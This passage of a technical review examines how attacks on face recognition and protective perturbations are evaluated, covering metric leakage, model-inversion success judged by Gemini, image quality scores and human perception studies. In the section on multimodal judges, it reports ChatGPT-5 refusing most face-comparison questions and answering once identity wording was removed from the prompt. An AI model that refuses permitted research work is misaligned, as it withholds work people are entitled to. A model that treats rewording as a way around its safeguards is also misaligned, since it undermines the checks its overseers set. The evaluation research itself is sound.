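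Training can introduce the same circularity. *LAFR* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores blurred and compressed face photographs and measures lost identity with ArcFace embeddings. Its training normally includes an identity term based on CLIP. When the researchers replaced this with a term based on ArcFace, the identity error fell from 42.45 to 38.42, but four other measures became worse, including the error in the position of facial landmarks, which rose from 2.750 to 2.895. The researchers call this "metric leakage" and use ArcFace only for evaluation. They did not score the two versions with a second recogniser, so the result does not show whether any of the identity gain was real.

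GFPGAN, a competing method in the same study, was trained with an ArcFace loss term. It leads on ArcFace similarity, with 0.722 against 0.686 for LAFR, but its landmark error is 4.085. Comparing the two by ArcFace similarity alone would favour the method trained on that measure.

The recogniser used for evaluation can be more or less independent of the one under attack. ElasticFace, the unfamiliar recogniser in the table above, has the same IResNet100 architecture as the ArcFace model under attack. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues used versions of the two that were also trained on the same photograph collection, MS-Celeb-1M. An image that exploits a quirk of one could well exploit the same quirk in the other. FaceNet was a stronger choice for Razzhigaev and colleagues because it differed from ArcFace in both architecture and training photographs. *LBFTI* also reports an advantage on five other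 recognisers, including FaceNet, which is better evidence than the ElasticFace result alone.

### Reference points from real photographs

A success rate for reconstructions means little without the rate for real photographs, scored by the same recogniser at the same threshold. The rate at which real photographs of the same person match each other is a practical ceiling for the type-II rate. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues measured this rate for six recognisers at an FAR of 0.1%. On LFW, ArcFace matched 96.40% of genuine pairs, while a RepVGG-based recogniser matched only 58.07%. A type-II rate of 58% would therefore be mediocre against ArcFace but would equal the rate for real photographs against the RepVGG-based recogniser.

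By this measure, LBFTI's 95.1% on LFW leaves almost no room for improvement. On AgeDB, ElasticFace matched 97.57% of genuine pairs but only 24.9% of LBFTI's reconstructions with other photographs of the person. If the two studies used similar pairs, most of that drop comes from the reconstructions and little from ageing. But the pairs may differ, because AgeDB allows both small and large age gaps, so a study should measure the match rate for genuine pairs on its own data.

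A reconstruction should score higher on similarity to the target than a different person's face does. That person should resemble the reconstruction in age, sex and general appearance, because a generator can get those right and still produce the wrong person. For the general encoders in George and colleagues' study, even a random stranger's face might have scored as high as the reconstructions did.

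A third reference point is a real photograph that the attack or generator never received. *MYSTIQUE* (Cheng, Hyde and colleagues, 2026) provides one for identity transfer, which replaces a person's face in a picture with someone else's. Each method received 24 photographs of the target person, and ArcFace scored the result's similarity to 24 others. A real photograph scored 0.677 on average, InSwapper's faces scored 0.715, and faces from the paper's own method scored 0.601. Human raters nearly always thought the paper's method produced a better likeness than InSwapper, whose faces mostly kept the jawline of the person in the original picture.

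A generated face can beat a real photograph without any hidden adversarial pattern. Cheng and colleagues gave methods such as InSwapper the average of the target's embeddings, and averaging cancels out the pose and lighting of individual pictures. Suppose every two real photographs of a person have a similarity *c*. The average of *M* embeddings then has a similarity to a new photograph of

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1+(M-1)c}{M}}}$$

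With *c* = 0.677 and *M* = 24, this is about 0.81. A generator that reproduced the average embedding perfectly would get this score, which is well above that of a typical photograph of the person. Above the level of real photographs, a higher score no longer means a better likeness, and Cheng and colleagues leave such scores out of their ranking.

### A separate classifier for model inversion

Model inversion usually tries to reconstruct the face of a person in the training data rather than a particular photograph. The standard test uses a second classifier, trained on the same private photographs as the attacked model to identify the same people. The attack succeeds if this classifier assigns the reconstruction to the intended person. The test looks independent because the attack didn't use the second classifier.

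Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, checked it against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a multimodal model that takes both images and text as input. They gave the model each reconstruction alongside four real photographs of the target and asked whether it showed the same person. They told the model to allow for ageing, lighting, hairstyle and glasses, and to answer only yes or no. The study covers 27 combinations of five attacks, four defences and nine target models. Of these, 26 use faces from FaceScrub or CelebA and one uses dog breeds. Judging about 72,000 images cost around $21.

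One setup attacks a ResNet18 classifier trained on FaceScrub's 530 people, using a method called PPA. Gemini accepted 28.37% of the reconstructions, whereas the standard classifier accepted 91.39%. Taking Gemini's answers as correct, the standard classifier accepted 94.58% of the true likenesses and 90.09% of the false ones. The overall rate follows from these figures:

$$0.2837\times0.9458+0.7163\times0.9009\approx0.914$$

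(The study also gives the share of true likenesses that the classifier missed as 5.32%, which implies that it accepted 94.68%. With that figure the sum is exactly 91.39%.)

In a batch of 1,000 reconstructions, the classifier would accept about 268 true likenesses and 645 false ones. A reconstruction has a 28.4% chance of being a true likeness before the standard test and a 29.4% chance after passing it, so a pass is almost no evidence that the face shows the right person.

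| Attack, target model and source of the generator's training images | Success by Gemini | Success by standard classifier | True likenesses the classifier accepts | False likenesses the classifier accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, ResNet18, FFHQ | 28.37% | 91.39% | 94.58% | 90.09% |
| PLGMI, VGG16, CelebA | 73.73% | 98.73% | 98.46% | 99.49% |
| IFGMI, ResNet18, faces in artworks | 1.56% | 72.50% | 90.91% | 72.21% |
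| KEDMI, VGG16, FFHQ | 38.07% | 42.47% | 44.31% | 41.33% |

No setup exceeded 80% according to Gemini. In the most extreme case, the third row, a generator trained on artworks produced almost no likenesses, yet its success rate on the standard test would be 72.50%.

In the last row, the two overall rates are close, but the classifier accepted true and false likenesses almost equally often. The two methods agreed on only about 53% of individual images, and two independent methods with the same acceptance rates would agree on 52% by chance. Similar overall rates are therefore not evidence that two methods measure the same thing.

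A reconstructed face that fails an identity test can still reveal private information. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues point out that reconstructions may show a person's age, sex and ethnicity, and neither Gemini's yes-or-no answer nor the standard classifier measures this leakage.

### When the measure changes the ranking

The standard test inflates some scores more than others, which distorts comparisons between results. On that test, the PPA attack scored 11.91 percentage points higher against ResNet18 than against a model called MaxViT, but by Gemini's answers it scored 1.82 points lower against ResNet18. The defences, all tested on a ResNet101 target, also rank differently under the two measures.

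| Defence | Attack success by standard classifier | Attack success by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.69% | 28.68% |
| Removing some skip connections (RoLSS) | 43.47% | 19.46% |
| Removing them in a second training stage (TTS) | 42.52% | 18.44% |
| Training only the later layers on private data (TL) | 34.17% | 25.09% |
| Negative label smoothing (LS) | 16.56% | 10.54% |

(Skip connections carry signals past some of a network's layers. Negative label smoothing changes the labels the network learns from.)

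On the standard test, TL ranks as the second-best of the four defences, reducing attack success by 50.5 points. Measured by Gemini's answers, the reduction is 3.6 points, the smallest of the four. Ho and colleagues suggest that TL makes the target model's internal features less like those of the scoring classifier, so false likenesses stop transferring from one to the other. If so, most of TL's apparent protection comes from disrupting the test rather than from hiding faces.

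### False likenesses as adversarial examples

Model inversion searches for an image to which the target model gives a high probability of being the chosen person. Nothing in that search requires the image to look like the person, apart from a generator that keeps it looking like a face. Ho and colleagues connect the false likenesses to a known kind of adversarial example, in which an image changes so much that a person would classify it differently, but the model does not. In their notation, *f* is the model, *f*<sub>oracle</sub> an ideal judge, *x* the original and *x*<sup>adv</sup> the adversarial image:

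$$f(x^{\mathrm{adv}})=f(x)\quad\text{and}\quad f_{\mathrm{oracle}}(x^{\mathrm{adv}})\neq f_{\mathrm{oracle}}(x)$$

Researchers call adversarial examples "Type I" when they change a person's answer but not the model's. The name is unrelated to the type-I test for templates. Dodging with faint noise instead changes the model's answer but not a person's.

A false likeness that fools the target model meets both conditions by definition, but the equations can't explain why such images also fool a second classifier. To investigate this, the researchers ran a control using the reconstructions that Gemini had rejected and an equal number of real FFHQ photographs, each paired at random with a FaceScrub identity. Both sets show the wrong person, but only the reconstructions had gone through an attack.

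| Attack and scoring classifier | Rejected reconstructions assigned to the target | Random real photographs assigned to their paired identity |
|---|---|---|
| PPA, InceptionV3 | 89.04% | 0.94% |
| PPA, MaxViT | 73.95% | 0.22% |
| PLGMI, FaceNet112 | 97.55% | 0.00% |

Adversarial examples are known to transfer between models that share a task and training data, and the researchers interpret the large gap as a sign of such transfer. The gap certainly shows that the attack produces something both classifiers associate with the target.

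The classifier may not be responding to an adversarial pattern, however. A reconstruction may have the target's hair, age and face shape and still show the wrong person. The standard classifier has no option for "none of these people", so such a face only has to resemble the target more than it resembles the other 529 people in FaceScrub. Random photographs aren't chosen to resemble the target, so photographs of real lookalikes would be a fairer control. If the classifier rarely assigned the lookalikes to the target, the adversarial explanation would be much stronger. Under either explanation, the standard test accepts faces that don't show the right person.

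### Errors of the multimodal judge

Gemini makes mistakes too. Ho and colleagues first tested several models on real FaceScrub photographs, where the labels give the right answer.

| Model and prompt | Yes to the same person | Yes to a different person | Refusals, same / different person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 93.84% | 4.41% | 0% / 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.51% | 5.50% | 0% / 0% |
| ChatGPT-5, original prompt | 17.50% | 0.09% | 79.83% / 76.86% |
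| ChatGPT-5, identity wording removed | 95.19% | 5.57% | 1.94% / 1.11% |

(The study gives Gemini's rate of "no" answers for the same person as 3.16%. With no refusals, the two rates should add up to 100% but come to 97%, so at least one is wrong.)

ChatGPT-5 refused to answer more than three quarters of the questions under the original prompt. Once the researchers removed references to identity from the prompt, it performed about as well as Gemini. Its low score was due to a usage policy, not an inability to compare faces. Counting refusals as "no" would have made almost every attack appear to fail.

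A false "yes" rate is equivalent to an FAR, so a rate of 4.41% is 44 times the 0.1% FAR that studies of template inversion commonly use. Gemini's false "yes" rate on CelebA was 8.25%. The artwork generator's 1.56% success rate is below both of these rates, so it is not evidence that the attack ever worked.

Gemini's answers were fairly stable. On the PPA setup with ResNet18, switching to the newer Gemini 2.5 changed the success rate from 28.37% to 29.08%. Changing the reference photographs moved it by about 0.4 points, and using three different wordings of the question moved it by about 3.2 points. But stable answers can still be consistently wrong, so the researchers also compared Gemini's answers with people's.

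Four people labelled each of 300 reconstructions from ten setups, and the researchers kept the 215 on which at least three of them agreed. If everyone answered yes or no, the other 85 (28%) were even splits and gave no human verdict to compare with Gemini's. On the images that were kept, Gemini accepted 95.16% of the faces that people had accepted and 22.88% of those they had rejected. It was about five times as likely to accept a wrong reconstruction as a real photograph of a stranger. This is probably partly because some wrong reconstructions closely resembled the right person, and Gemini may also share some of the classifier's weaknesses.

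In a separate comparison with human judgement, the false-positive rate was 15.13% for Gemini and 43.70% for the standard classifier. The study doesn't specify what these are percentages of. If they are shares of all the images, and people rejected about two thirds of them, 15.13% would be consistent with the 22.88% above, and the standard classifier would have accepted about 66% of the rejected faces. Either way, it made nearly three times as many false accepts as Gemini. Both 43.70% and 66% are well below the 90.09% in the worked example, but that figure comes from a single setup and treats Gemini's answers as the truth.

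Known error rates make it possible to correct a success rate. If a judge accepts a share *a* of true likenesses and *b* of false ones, and *q* of all images, the true share *p* is

$$p=\frac{q-b}{a-b}$$

For the PPA setup, *q* is 0.2837. We estimate *p* at about 27% using Gemini's error rates on real photographs, and about 8% using its error rates on reconstructions that people had labelled. The second estimate is rough, because those labels come from ten setups and Gemini may err more on some than on others. Both estimates are far below the 91.39% that the standard test would give.

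## Image quality scores and what they respond to

Altering a photograph so that face recognition no longer matches it to its subject is of little use to the person posting it if the alteration ruins the picture. Papers on attacks and protection tools therefore report image quality scores alongside success rates. Six scores are common, and they compare different things.

| Score | What it compares | Better when | Changes it can miss |
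|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | One altered image with its original, pixel by pixel | Higher | Where the change is and what pattern it forms |
| SSIM | One altered image with its original, in small windows | Higher | Smooth shifts in brightness, noise in textured areas |
| LPIPS | One altered image with its original, through a neural network's features | Lower | Damage to a small area, changes designed to fool the network |
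| FID | A set of images with a set of real photographs | Lower | Faults in the face itself, faces assigned to the wrong people |
| BRISQUE | One image, with no original | Lower | A wrong or malformed face with natural texture |
| SER-FIQ | One face image, with no original | Higher | Visible damage that leaves the embedding stable, a changed identity |

### PSNR and the place of the change

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between corresponding pixel values:

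$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is measured in decibels (dB), and a perturbation budget sets a lower limit on it. If an attack changes every pixel value by 16 out of 255, the mean squared error (MSE) is 256 and the PSNR is 24.05 dB. A change of 8 everywhere gives 30.07 dB. Real attacks usually score a little above this limit because they change some pixels by less than the budget allows. Parlayıcı and colleagues measured 26.18 dB for MI-FGSM at a budget of 16, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 12.5.

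Because the MSE is an average, the location of a change has no effect on PSNR. Suppose one attack changes every value in a 256 × 256 photograph by 4, and another changes only a patch of 26 × 26 pixels around one eye, about 1% of the picture, by 40. In both cases the MSE is about 16 and the PSNR is about 36 dB. Most people would overlook the faint noise, but the patch is a strong mark on a part of the face where viewers tend to look.

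Changing fewer pixels also raises PSNR, because the score is based on the error averaged over all pixels. *Location Matters* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAL, a protection tool that changes only 5% of a photograph's pixels to stop image generators from learning the person's face. On VGGFace2, SEAL reached 41.08 dB, while Mist, an older tool with the same limit on the change per pixel, reached 28.62 dB. If every changed pixel were changed by the full limit, restricting the changes to 5% of the pixels would by itself add 13.0 dB.

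### SSIM and local structure

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images and averages the results. For windows *x* and *y* with means *μ*, standard deviations *σ* and covariance *σ<sub>xy</sub>*, the usual form is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

The constants, usually 6.5 and 58.5 for pixel values from 0 to 255, keep the fraction stable in flat or dark areas. Identical windows score 1.

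Changes of the same numerical size can have very different effects on SSIM. In a smooth patch of skin with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 5, brightening every pixel by 12.5 gives an SSIM of 0.996, but adding random noise with a standard deviation of 12.5 gives about 0.41. In a patch of hair with a standard deviation of 40, the same noise gives about 0.95. PSNR is 26.2 dB in all three cases.

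This helps to explain a disagreement in the quality scores that Ahmadieh and Karimian published for Adv-TGD and five other impersonation methods.

| Method | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | FID | Average impersonation success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM | 33.21 | 0.924 | 38.73 | 50.04% |
| Adv-Diffusion | 27.85 | 0.805 | 22.58 | 57.14% |
| DiffAM | 20.53 | 0.886 | 26.10 | 74.49% |
| Adv-CPG | 28.23 | 0.897 | 26.07 | 79.65% |
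| DiffAIM | 24.39 | 0.739 | 23.23 | 82.85% |
| Adv-TGD | 28.18 | 0.981 | 25.90 | 85.90% |

TIP-IM has the best PSNR, Adv-TGD the best SSIM and Adv-Diffusion the best FID. TIP-IM has a better PSNR than Adv-TGD because it changes the image less, with a root-mean-square change of 5.6 compared with 9.9. Adv-TGD has a better SSIM because it redraws the face with a diffusion model and mostly changes broad features such as the jawline, while TIP-IM adds noise that disturbs the texture of smooth skin. Adv-TGD scores better on SSIM even though its redrawn face may look more like someone else. Ahmadieh and Karimian argue that structure matters more than FID for an attack that should go unnoticed, and prioritising structure ranks their own method, Adv-TGD, first.

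The amount of untouched background affects these scores too. Adv-TGD pastes the altered face back into the original picture. PSNR is 4.0 dB higher when changes of a given size cover 40% of a picture than when they cover all of it. In Ahmadieh and Karimian's own test, editing the full image instead of the masked face lowered PSNR from 28.18 to 23.54 dB. Scores for the face area alone would make the methods easier to compare.

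Some of the published PSNR figures are also uncertain. Ahmadieh and Karimian's paper on their other attack, DiffAttack, repeats the FID and SSIM figures for the five older methods, but its PSNR figures are 1.00 dB higher for Adv-Diffusion and DiffAIM and 1.76 dB higher for Adv-CPG. With those figures, Adv-TGD would rank fourth on PSNR instead of third.

Any score that compares an image with its original also depends on how the researcher prepared the original. Parlayıcı and colleagues checked their stored images against originals they had shrunk. When they used the attack's resizing method to shrink the originals, the largest change to any pixel was 16 out of 255, as intended. When they used a different method, it was 53.

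### LPIPS and damage to small areas

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), which Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares what a neural network computes from each image. The network is usually one that has learned to classify objects. At several layers *l*, it produces a list of features for each position in the image. The software scales each list to length 1, takes the difference between the two images, and averages the squared differences over all positions:

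$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,y)=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\|w_l\odot\left(\phi^l_{hw}(x)-\phi^l_{hw}(y)\right)\right\|_2^2$$

Here *φ* is the scaled list, and *H* and *W* are the layer's height and width. Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights *w* to people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. LPIPS therefore reflects human perception better than PSNR does, but averaging over positions can still hide damage to a small area.

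For example, the pixels SEAL selected clustered around the eyes and nose when it had no rule to spread them out. Yang and colleagues found that removing this rule worsened LPIPS within the face from 0.03 to 0.05 but slightly improved LPIPS for the whole picture, from 0.07 to 0.06. The test covered only ten people, and the differences are small at two decimal places, but the whole-picture score clearly did not reflect the clustering.

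LPIPS can also improve while the other scores get worse, so reporting it alone can hide a decline in the others. When Parlayıcı and colleagues prepared MI-FGSM through an aligned crop, as described earlier, LPIPS improved from 0.318 to 0.297, but PSNR fell from 26.18 to 25.87 dB, SSIM fell from 0.641 to 0.633, and FID rose from 91.5 to 100.0. The researchers attribute the disagreement to the perturbation moving onto the face.

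### FID and faces

For the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a network called Inception-V3 computes 2,048 features for every image in both sets, and the software summarises each set by the mean *μ* and covariance matrix *Σ* of those features. For real images *r* and generated or altered images *g*,

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

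Assigning every altered face to the wrong person would therefore leave FID unchanged.

Inception-V3 learned its features by sorting ImageNet images into classes of objects and animals, none of which is "person" or "face". Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, measured which parts of a picture affect FID most. They added one generated face at a time to a set of 49,999 and traced its influence on the score. For faces generated in the style of FFHQ, the most influential areas were mostly outside the face, often on objects such as seat belts and bow ties. For cats, which have ImageNet classes, the influential areas were much more on the animal.

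The researchers then lowered FID without changing any images. They generated 250,000 faces and selected 50,000 whose features, taken together, matched those of the real photographs more closely. This cut FID by 66%, from 5.30 to 1.78. Faces likely to be selected had about as many visible faults as the others. When the researchers recalculated the distance with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, it fell by only 4%.

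Using a network trained on ImageNet to help train a generator can cause the same problem by accident. Projected FastGAN, which was trained this way, reached about the same FID as StyleGAN2, although its faces were more distorted. The CLIP-based distance rated StyleGAN2 much better, in line with human preferences. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID reliable for tracking one model through training, but they warn against relying on it to compare models with different designs, as most tables in attack papers do.

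Celona, Bianco and Schettini (2026), in *Face anonymization preserving facial expressions and photometric realism*, calculated both standard and CLIP-based FID for nine anonymisation methods on CelebA-HQ. CIAGAN had the best standard FID, 1.78, and the worst CLIP-based FID, 34.00. The 1.78 may be a misprint, since the next best method scored 10.54. But the order of other methods changed too. The researchers' own method was better than G²Face on standard FID (10.54 against 16.32) and worse on CLIP-based FID (8.27 against 5.77). However, *Exploring and Exploiting Stability in Latent Flow Matching* (2026) found the two versions largely consistent for generated ImageNet pictures, whose subjects are those Inception-V3 learned to classify.

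### Small samples and resizing

FID is usually too high when the sets are small. With only one feature, it reduces to

$$(m_1-m_2)^2+(s_1-s_2)^2$$

where *m* and *s* are the means and standard deviations of the two sets. Both terms are squares, so if two sets come from the same source and the true distance is 0, random differences between the samples can only push the estimate up. With all 2,048 features and two independent sets of *N* images, the term for the means alone adds 2Tr(*Σ*)/*N* on average. That is 50 times as much for 1,000 images as for the customary 50,000.

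A covariance matrix estimated from *N* images has a rank of at most *N* − 1. Attack papers commonly use 1,000 images, which leaves at least 1,049 of the 2,048 directions with no measured variation.

Bińkowski and colleagues described this bias in 2018 and proposed the kernel inception distance (KID), whose estimate is correct on average at any sample size. In 2020, Chong and Forsyth showed that the size of the bias depends on the generator, so even FIDs from equally large samples may rank generators wrongly. They calculated FID at several sample sizes and extrapolated to an infinite sample. However, KID normally uses the same Inception-V3 features as FID, and the selected faces in Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' experiment distorted both scores equally. A small test on faces therefore needs both a different feature network and a correction for sample size.

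FID also depends on which real photographs are used for comparison. Parlayıcı and colleagues compared 1,000 altered photographs with their own originals, so unaltered photographs would score exactly 0 at any sample size. Two separate sets of real photographs would score above 0, so FIDs from the two designs are not comparable.

Inception-V3 takes inputs of 299 × 299 pixels, so the software has to resize most photographs first. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu showed in 2022 that common image libraries resize images differently. Some skip the smoothing that prevents jagged edges, and that alone changes FID. The researchers proposed a shared program that resizes all images the same way.

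### Scores without an original

BRISQUE estimates quality from a single image. For each pixel, the software subtracts the average of the surrounding area and divides by that area's standard deviation. In natural photographs these values follow a regular bell-shaped curve, which noise, blur and compression distort. The software describes the shape of this curve, and of similar curves for neighbouring pixels, with a total of 36 numbers across two image sizes. A model fitted to human ratings converts them into a score, usually between 0 and 100. The procedure does not check whether the picture contains a face, so a face with three eyes could score well if its texture were natural.

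SER-FIQ estimates how useful a face image is to a recogniser. The software runs the image through the recogniser *m* times, often 100, and switches off a different random part of the network each time. If the embeddings *e* stay close together, the score is near 1:

$$q=\frac{2}{1+\exp\left(\frac{2}{m^2}\sum_{i<j}\|e_i-e_j\|_2\right)}$$

A quality score based on embedding stability depends on the recogniser and does not measure whose face it is. A successful impersonation that produces a stable embedding of the wrong person can score as well as a clear photograph of the right one.

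BRISQUE can show a loss of quality where SER-FIQ shows an improvement. Yang and colleagues had a generator learn people's faces from VGGFace2 photographs and then produce portraits of them. When the photographs were protected with the tool MYOPIA, BRISQUE for the portraits rose from 8.60 to 54.28, a large loss of quality, while SER-FIQ improved from 0.72 to 0.77. The portraits' average similarity to the real person barely changed, from 0.49 to 0.51. With SEAL, BRISQUE rose only to 34.43, but the similarity fell to 0.15. Ranking the tools by their effect on BRISQUE would have put MYOPIA first, although it did not hide the person's identity.

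### Good-looking pictures and useful ones

A photograph can lose visual quality and still be useful for recognition. Parlayıcı and colleagues compressed unprotected photographs heavily, at JPEG quality 30, and every one still matched its original. A protective perturbation should preserve visual quality while making the photograph less useful for recognition. A low SER-FIQ score might therefore count as a success, but it could also cause the photograph to fail the image quality check in systems like those Cao and colleagues described.

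Anonymised pictures are often used for other work, such as research on facial expressions, and FID is a poor guide to how well they suit it. In the comparison by Celona and colleagues, the method RiDDLE had the second-worst standard FID, 52.79, but it hid identity best, and a detector found a face in 99.86% of its pictures, the highest share. The researchers measured pose, expression, lighting and skin colour separately. They kept the last step of their own method, which worsened FID from 7.50 to 10.54 but cut the lighting error from 0.0208 to 0.0137.

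### Attacks on the scores themselves

LPIPS relies on a neural network, so an attacker can fool it in the same way they would fool a recogniser. *BiRQA* (Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2026) tested this on KADID-10k, a collection of distorted general photographs with human quality ratings. It measured how closely each score's ranking of the images matched the human ranking, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The attacker had full access to the scoring network and could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

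| Score | No attack | Range over four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.893 | 0.239 to 0.542 |
| TOPIQ | 0.938 | 0.269 to 0.524 |
| BiRQA | 0.954 | 0.295 to 0.568 |
| BiRQA with adversarial training | 0.941 | 0.597 to 0.832 |

(TOPIQ and BiRQA are newer learned scores that also need an original.)

Gushchin and colleagues' adversarial training leaves half the images in each batch unattacked as anchors. It penalises the network if an attacked image scores above an anchor that people rated higher, or below one they rated lower. This recovered much of the lost correlation, but the trained network's correlation still fell to 0.597 under the strongest attack.

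The human ratings were collected before the attacks, so a small part of the drop could reflect noise that people would also have marked down. The test also did not use face collections. Most face attacks target a recogniser rather than the quality score, so the result does not show that published LPIPS values are wrong. The risk is greatest when an attack includes a quality score in its own objective, because evaluating the images with that score is then circular, as it would be with a recogniser that helped to produce them.

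### Comparing attacks at equal quality

Attack success usually rises as an attacker changes the picture more, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the amount of change. In the table of impersonation methods above, Adv-TGD succeeded far more often than TIP-IM, but TIP-IM's mean squared change was less than a third as large. The table can't show which method would succeed more often at the same PSNR.

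Researchers can compare attack success at a fixed image quality, compare image quality at a fixed level of success, or vary the perturbation budget and plot success against quality. Parlayıcı and colleagues tested MI-FGSM at six budgets, and their results could be plotted this way.

| Budget (out of 255) | Lowest possible PSNR | Dodging rate, aligned crop |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30.1 dB | 1% |
| 12 | 26.5 dB | 14% |
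| 16 | 24.0 dB | 37% |
| 21 | 21.7 dB | 64% |
| 26 | 19.8 dB | 82% |
| 32 | 18.0 dB | 91% |

One attack could thus appear in a paper as nearly harmless or nearly unstoppable.

Two budgets with the same average can lower PSNR by different amounts, because PSNR depends on squared changes. Parlayıcı and colleagues also compared an even budget of 16 with one that averaged 16 but was larger on the face, up to 32. On aligned crops, the even version dodged 38.4% of the time and the face-weighted one 86.0%. The face-weighted version can lower PSNR further, but since no allowance exceeds 32 and the average is 16, the mean squared allowance is at most 32 × 16 = 512, and the lowest possible PSNR is at least 21.0 dB. An even budget would have to be between 26 and 32 to hide as many photographs, with a lowest possible PSNR of 18.0 to 19.8 dB. Face-weighting therefore offers a better trade-off between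 protection and PSNR, though its advantage might shrink or disappear if the score covered only the face, where its changes are largest.

In Ahmadieh and Karimian's test on one recogniser, Adv-TGD's usual mask beat full-image editing on success rate (91.0% to 88.5%), PSNR and SSIM. A narrower mask had slightly better PSNR and SSIM than the usual one but succeeded only 77.5% of the time, so the choice between the two masks depends on how much image quality the attacker would give up for a higher success rate.

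Quality scores alone can favour a tool that gives almost no protection. When Yang and colleagues placed SEAL's changes at random instead of choosing the pixels, LPIPS improved from 0.07 to 0.05. The generated faces then had a similarity of 0.68 to the real person, compared with 0.07 for the normal version and, in the main test, 0.71 without protection. The researchers also varied the share of changed pixels from 2% to 10% and plotted LPIPS against similarity, which shows how much protection the tool gives at each level of image quality.

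Attacks with the same budget can take different amounts of computing time. Parlayıcı and colleagues ran TIP-IM and MI-FGSM with the same budget and 50 steps each, but TIP-IM tries ten candidate targets at every step.

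## Human judgement and example images as evidence

Automatic quality scores are substitutes for human opinion, so some researchers ask people directly. They ask whether someone altered the picture, whether it is good enough to use, and whether it shows the same person as another picture. A black-and-white filter, for example, obviously changes a picture, but many people like the effect, and the person is still recognisable.

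Whether an altered photograph passes as the right person and whether it passes as untouched are separate questions, and a study of one can't answer the other. *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (2022) describes an experiment in which 49 observers compared a trusted photograph with a second one, without knowing that some of the pictures were morphs. They could answer only "match" or "nonmatch", so an observer who noticed a smudged hairline but thought the person was the same would have answered "match". The experiment therefore measured how often morphs pass as the right person, which may be more often than they pass as untouched photographs.

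Small changes in wording matter too. *Face-Off* (2020), an early study of protective perturbations, asked people whether they had "no problem in uploading this photo to social media" and whether they would upload it to stop websites from tagging their face automatically. The second wording adds a benefit to weigh against the damage to the picture, so the answer depends on how much someone cares about privacy as well as on how the picture looks.

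### Guessing, rating scales and attention checks

In a forced-choice task, observers must pick one of *k* options, so pure guessing is right 1/*k* of the time. If they know the answer in a share *c* of trials and guess in the rest, their accuracy *p* gives

$$c=\frac{kp-1}{k-1}$$

An accuracy of 80% therefore corresponds to real knowledge in 60% of trials with two options and 70% with three.

When observers are asked whether a picture is altered, the chance level depends on the share of pictures that are altered. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), which doesn't concern faces, each participant judged 50 images: ten pictures, each in a clean version and at four perturbation sizes from 1 to 8 out of 255. Someone who answered "altered" every time would be right 80% of the time. A useful report gives both the share of altered pictures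 that observers flag and the share of clean pictures they flag by mistake.

Rating scales measure how bad a picture looks to people. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) showed participants each image for two seconds and gave them ten seconds to score its artefacts from 1 to 5. All participants used the same room and the same 27-inch monitor. Each person rated 25 images from each of three attacks and 25 untouched originals. The originals provide a baseline, because people find faults in ordinary photographs too. If originals averaged 1.8 and attacked images 2.0, the attack would account for only 0.2 of the attacked images' score. Two seconds is realistic for someone scrolling through a feed but too short for an examiner looking for tampering.

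Attention checks are trials with an obvious answer. *Exploring the Lands Between* (Mecke, Buschek and colleagues, 2024) included pairs of identical pictures, and participants judged 98% of them to show the same person. *PerFace* (Kumagai, Wöhler and colleagues, 2025) was stricter and kept only the work of annotators who answered every check correctly. These checks catch people who click at random, but they can't show whether the remaining observers are good at hard comparisons.

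### Whether perturbation size predicts visibility

Attack papers usually argue that a change is invisible because it is small. In *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021) ran an early test of this claim with four dodging attacks on 500 pairs of LFW photographs.

The researchers recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and first showed them an untouched face and a heavily altered one. Each worker then labelled ten faces as altered, not altered or "can't tell". Eleven workers saw each face, and the researchers checked the majority label against whether the face had been altered, for 100 faces per setting. The table shows some of the results, with budgets in the study's own units. Size is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, and DSSIM is a dissimilarity score based on SSIM.

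| Attack and budget | Attack success | Average size | Average DSSIM | Faces labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, 12 | 85.2% | 4.71 | 0.015 | 47% |
| Bandits, 20 | 99.8% | 6.75 | 0.033 | 54% |
| NES, 25 | 100% | 6.57 | 0.031 | 68% |
| Square, 12 | 85.8% | 8.49 | 0.033 | 71% |
| NES, 50 | 100% | 9.14 | 0.062 | 82% |
| Square, 14 | 93.0% | 10.02 | 0.047 | 60% |
| Square, 16 | 96.0% | 11.60 | 0.052 | 95% |

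Larger changes were generally easier to see, but neither size nor DSSIM predicted visibility well. Bandits at a budget of 20 and Square at 12 had the same DSSIM, yet workers labelled 54% of faces correctly for one and 71% for the other. NES at 50 had a higher DSSIM than Square at 16 but was harder to spot. DSSIM was also closely correlated with size, so Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues argue that reporting both adds little.

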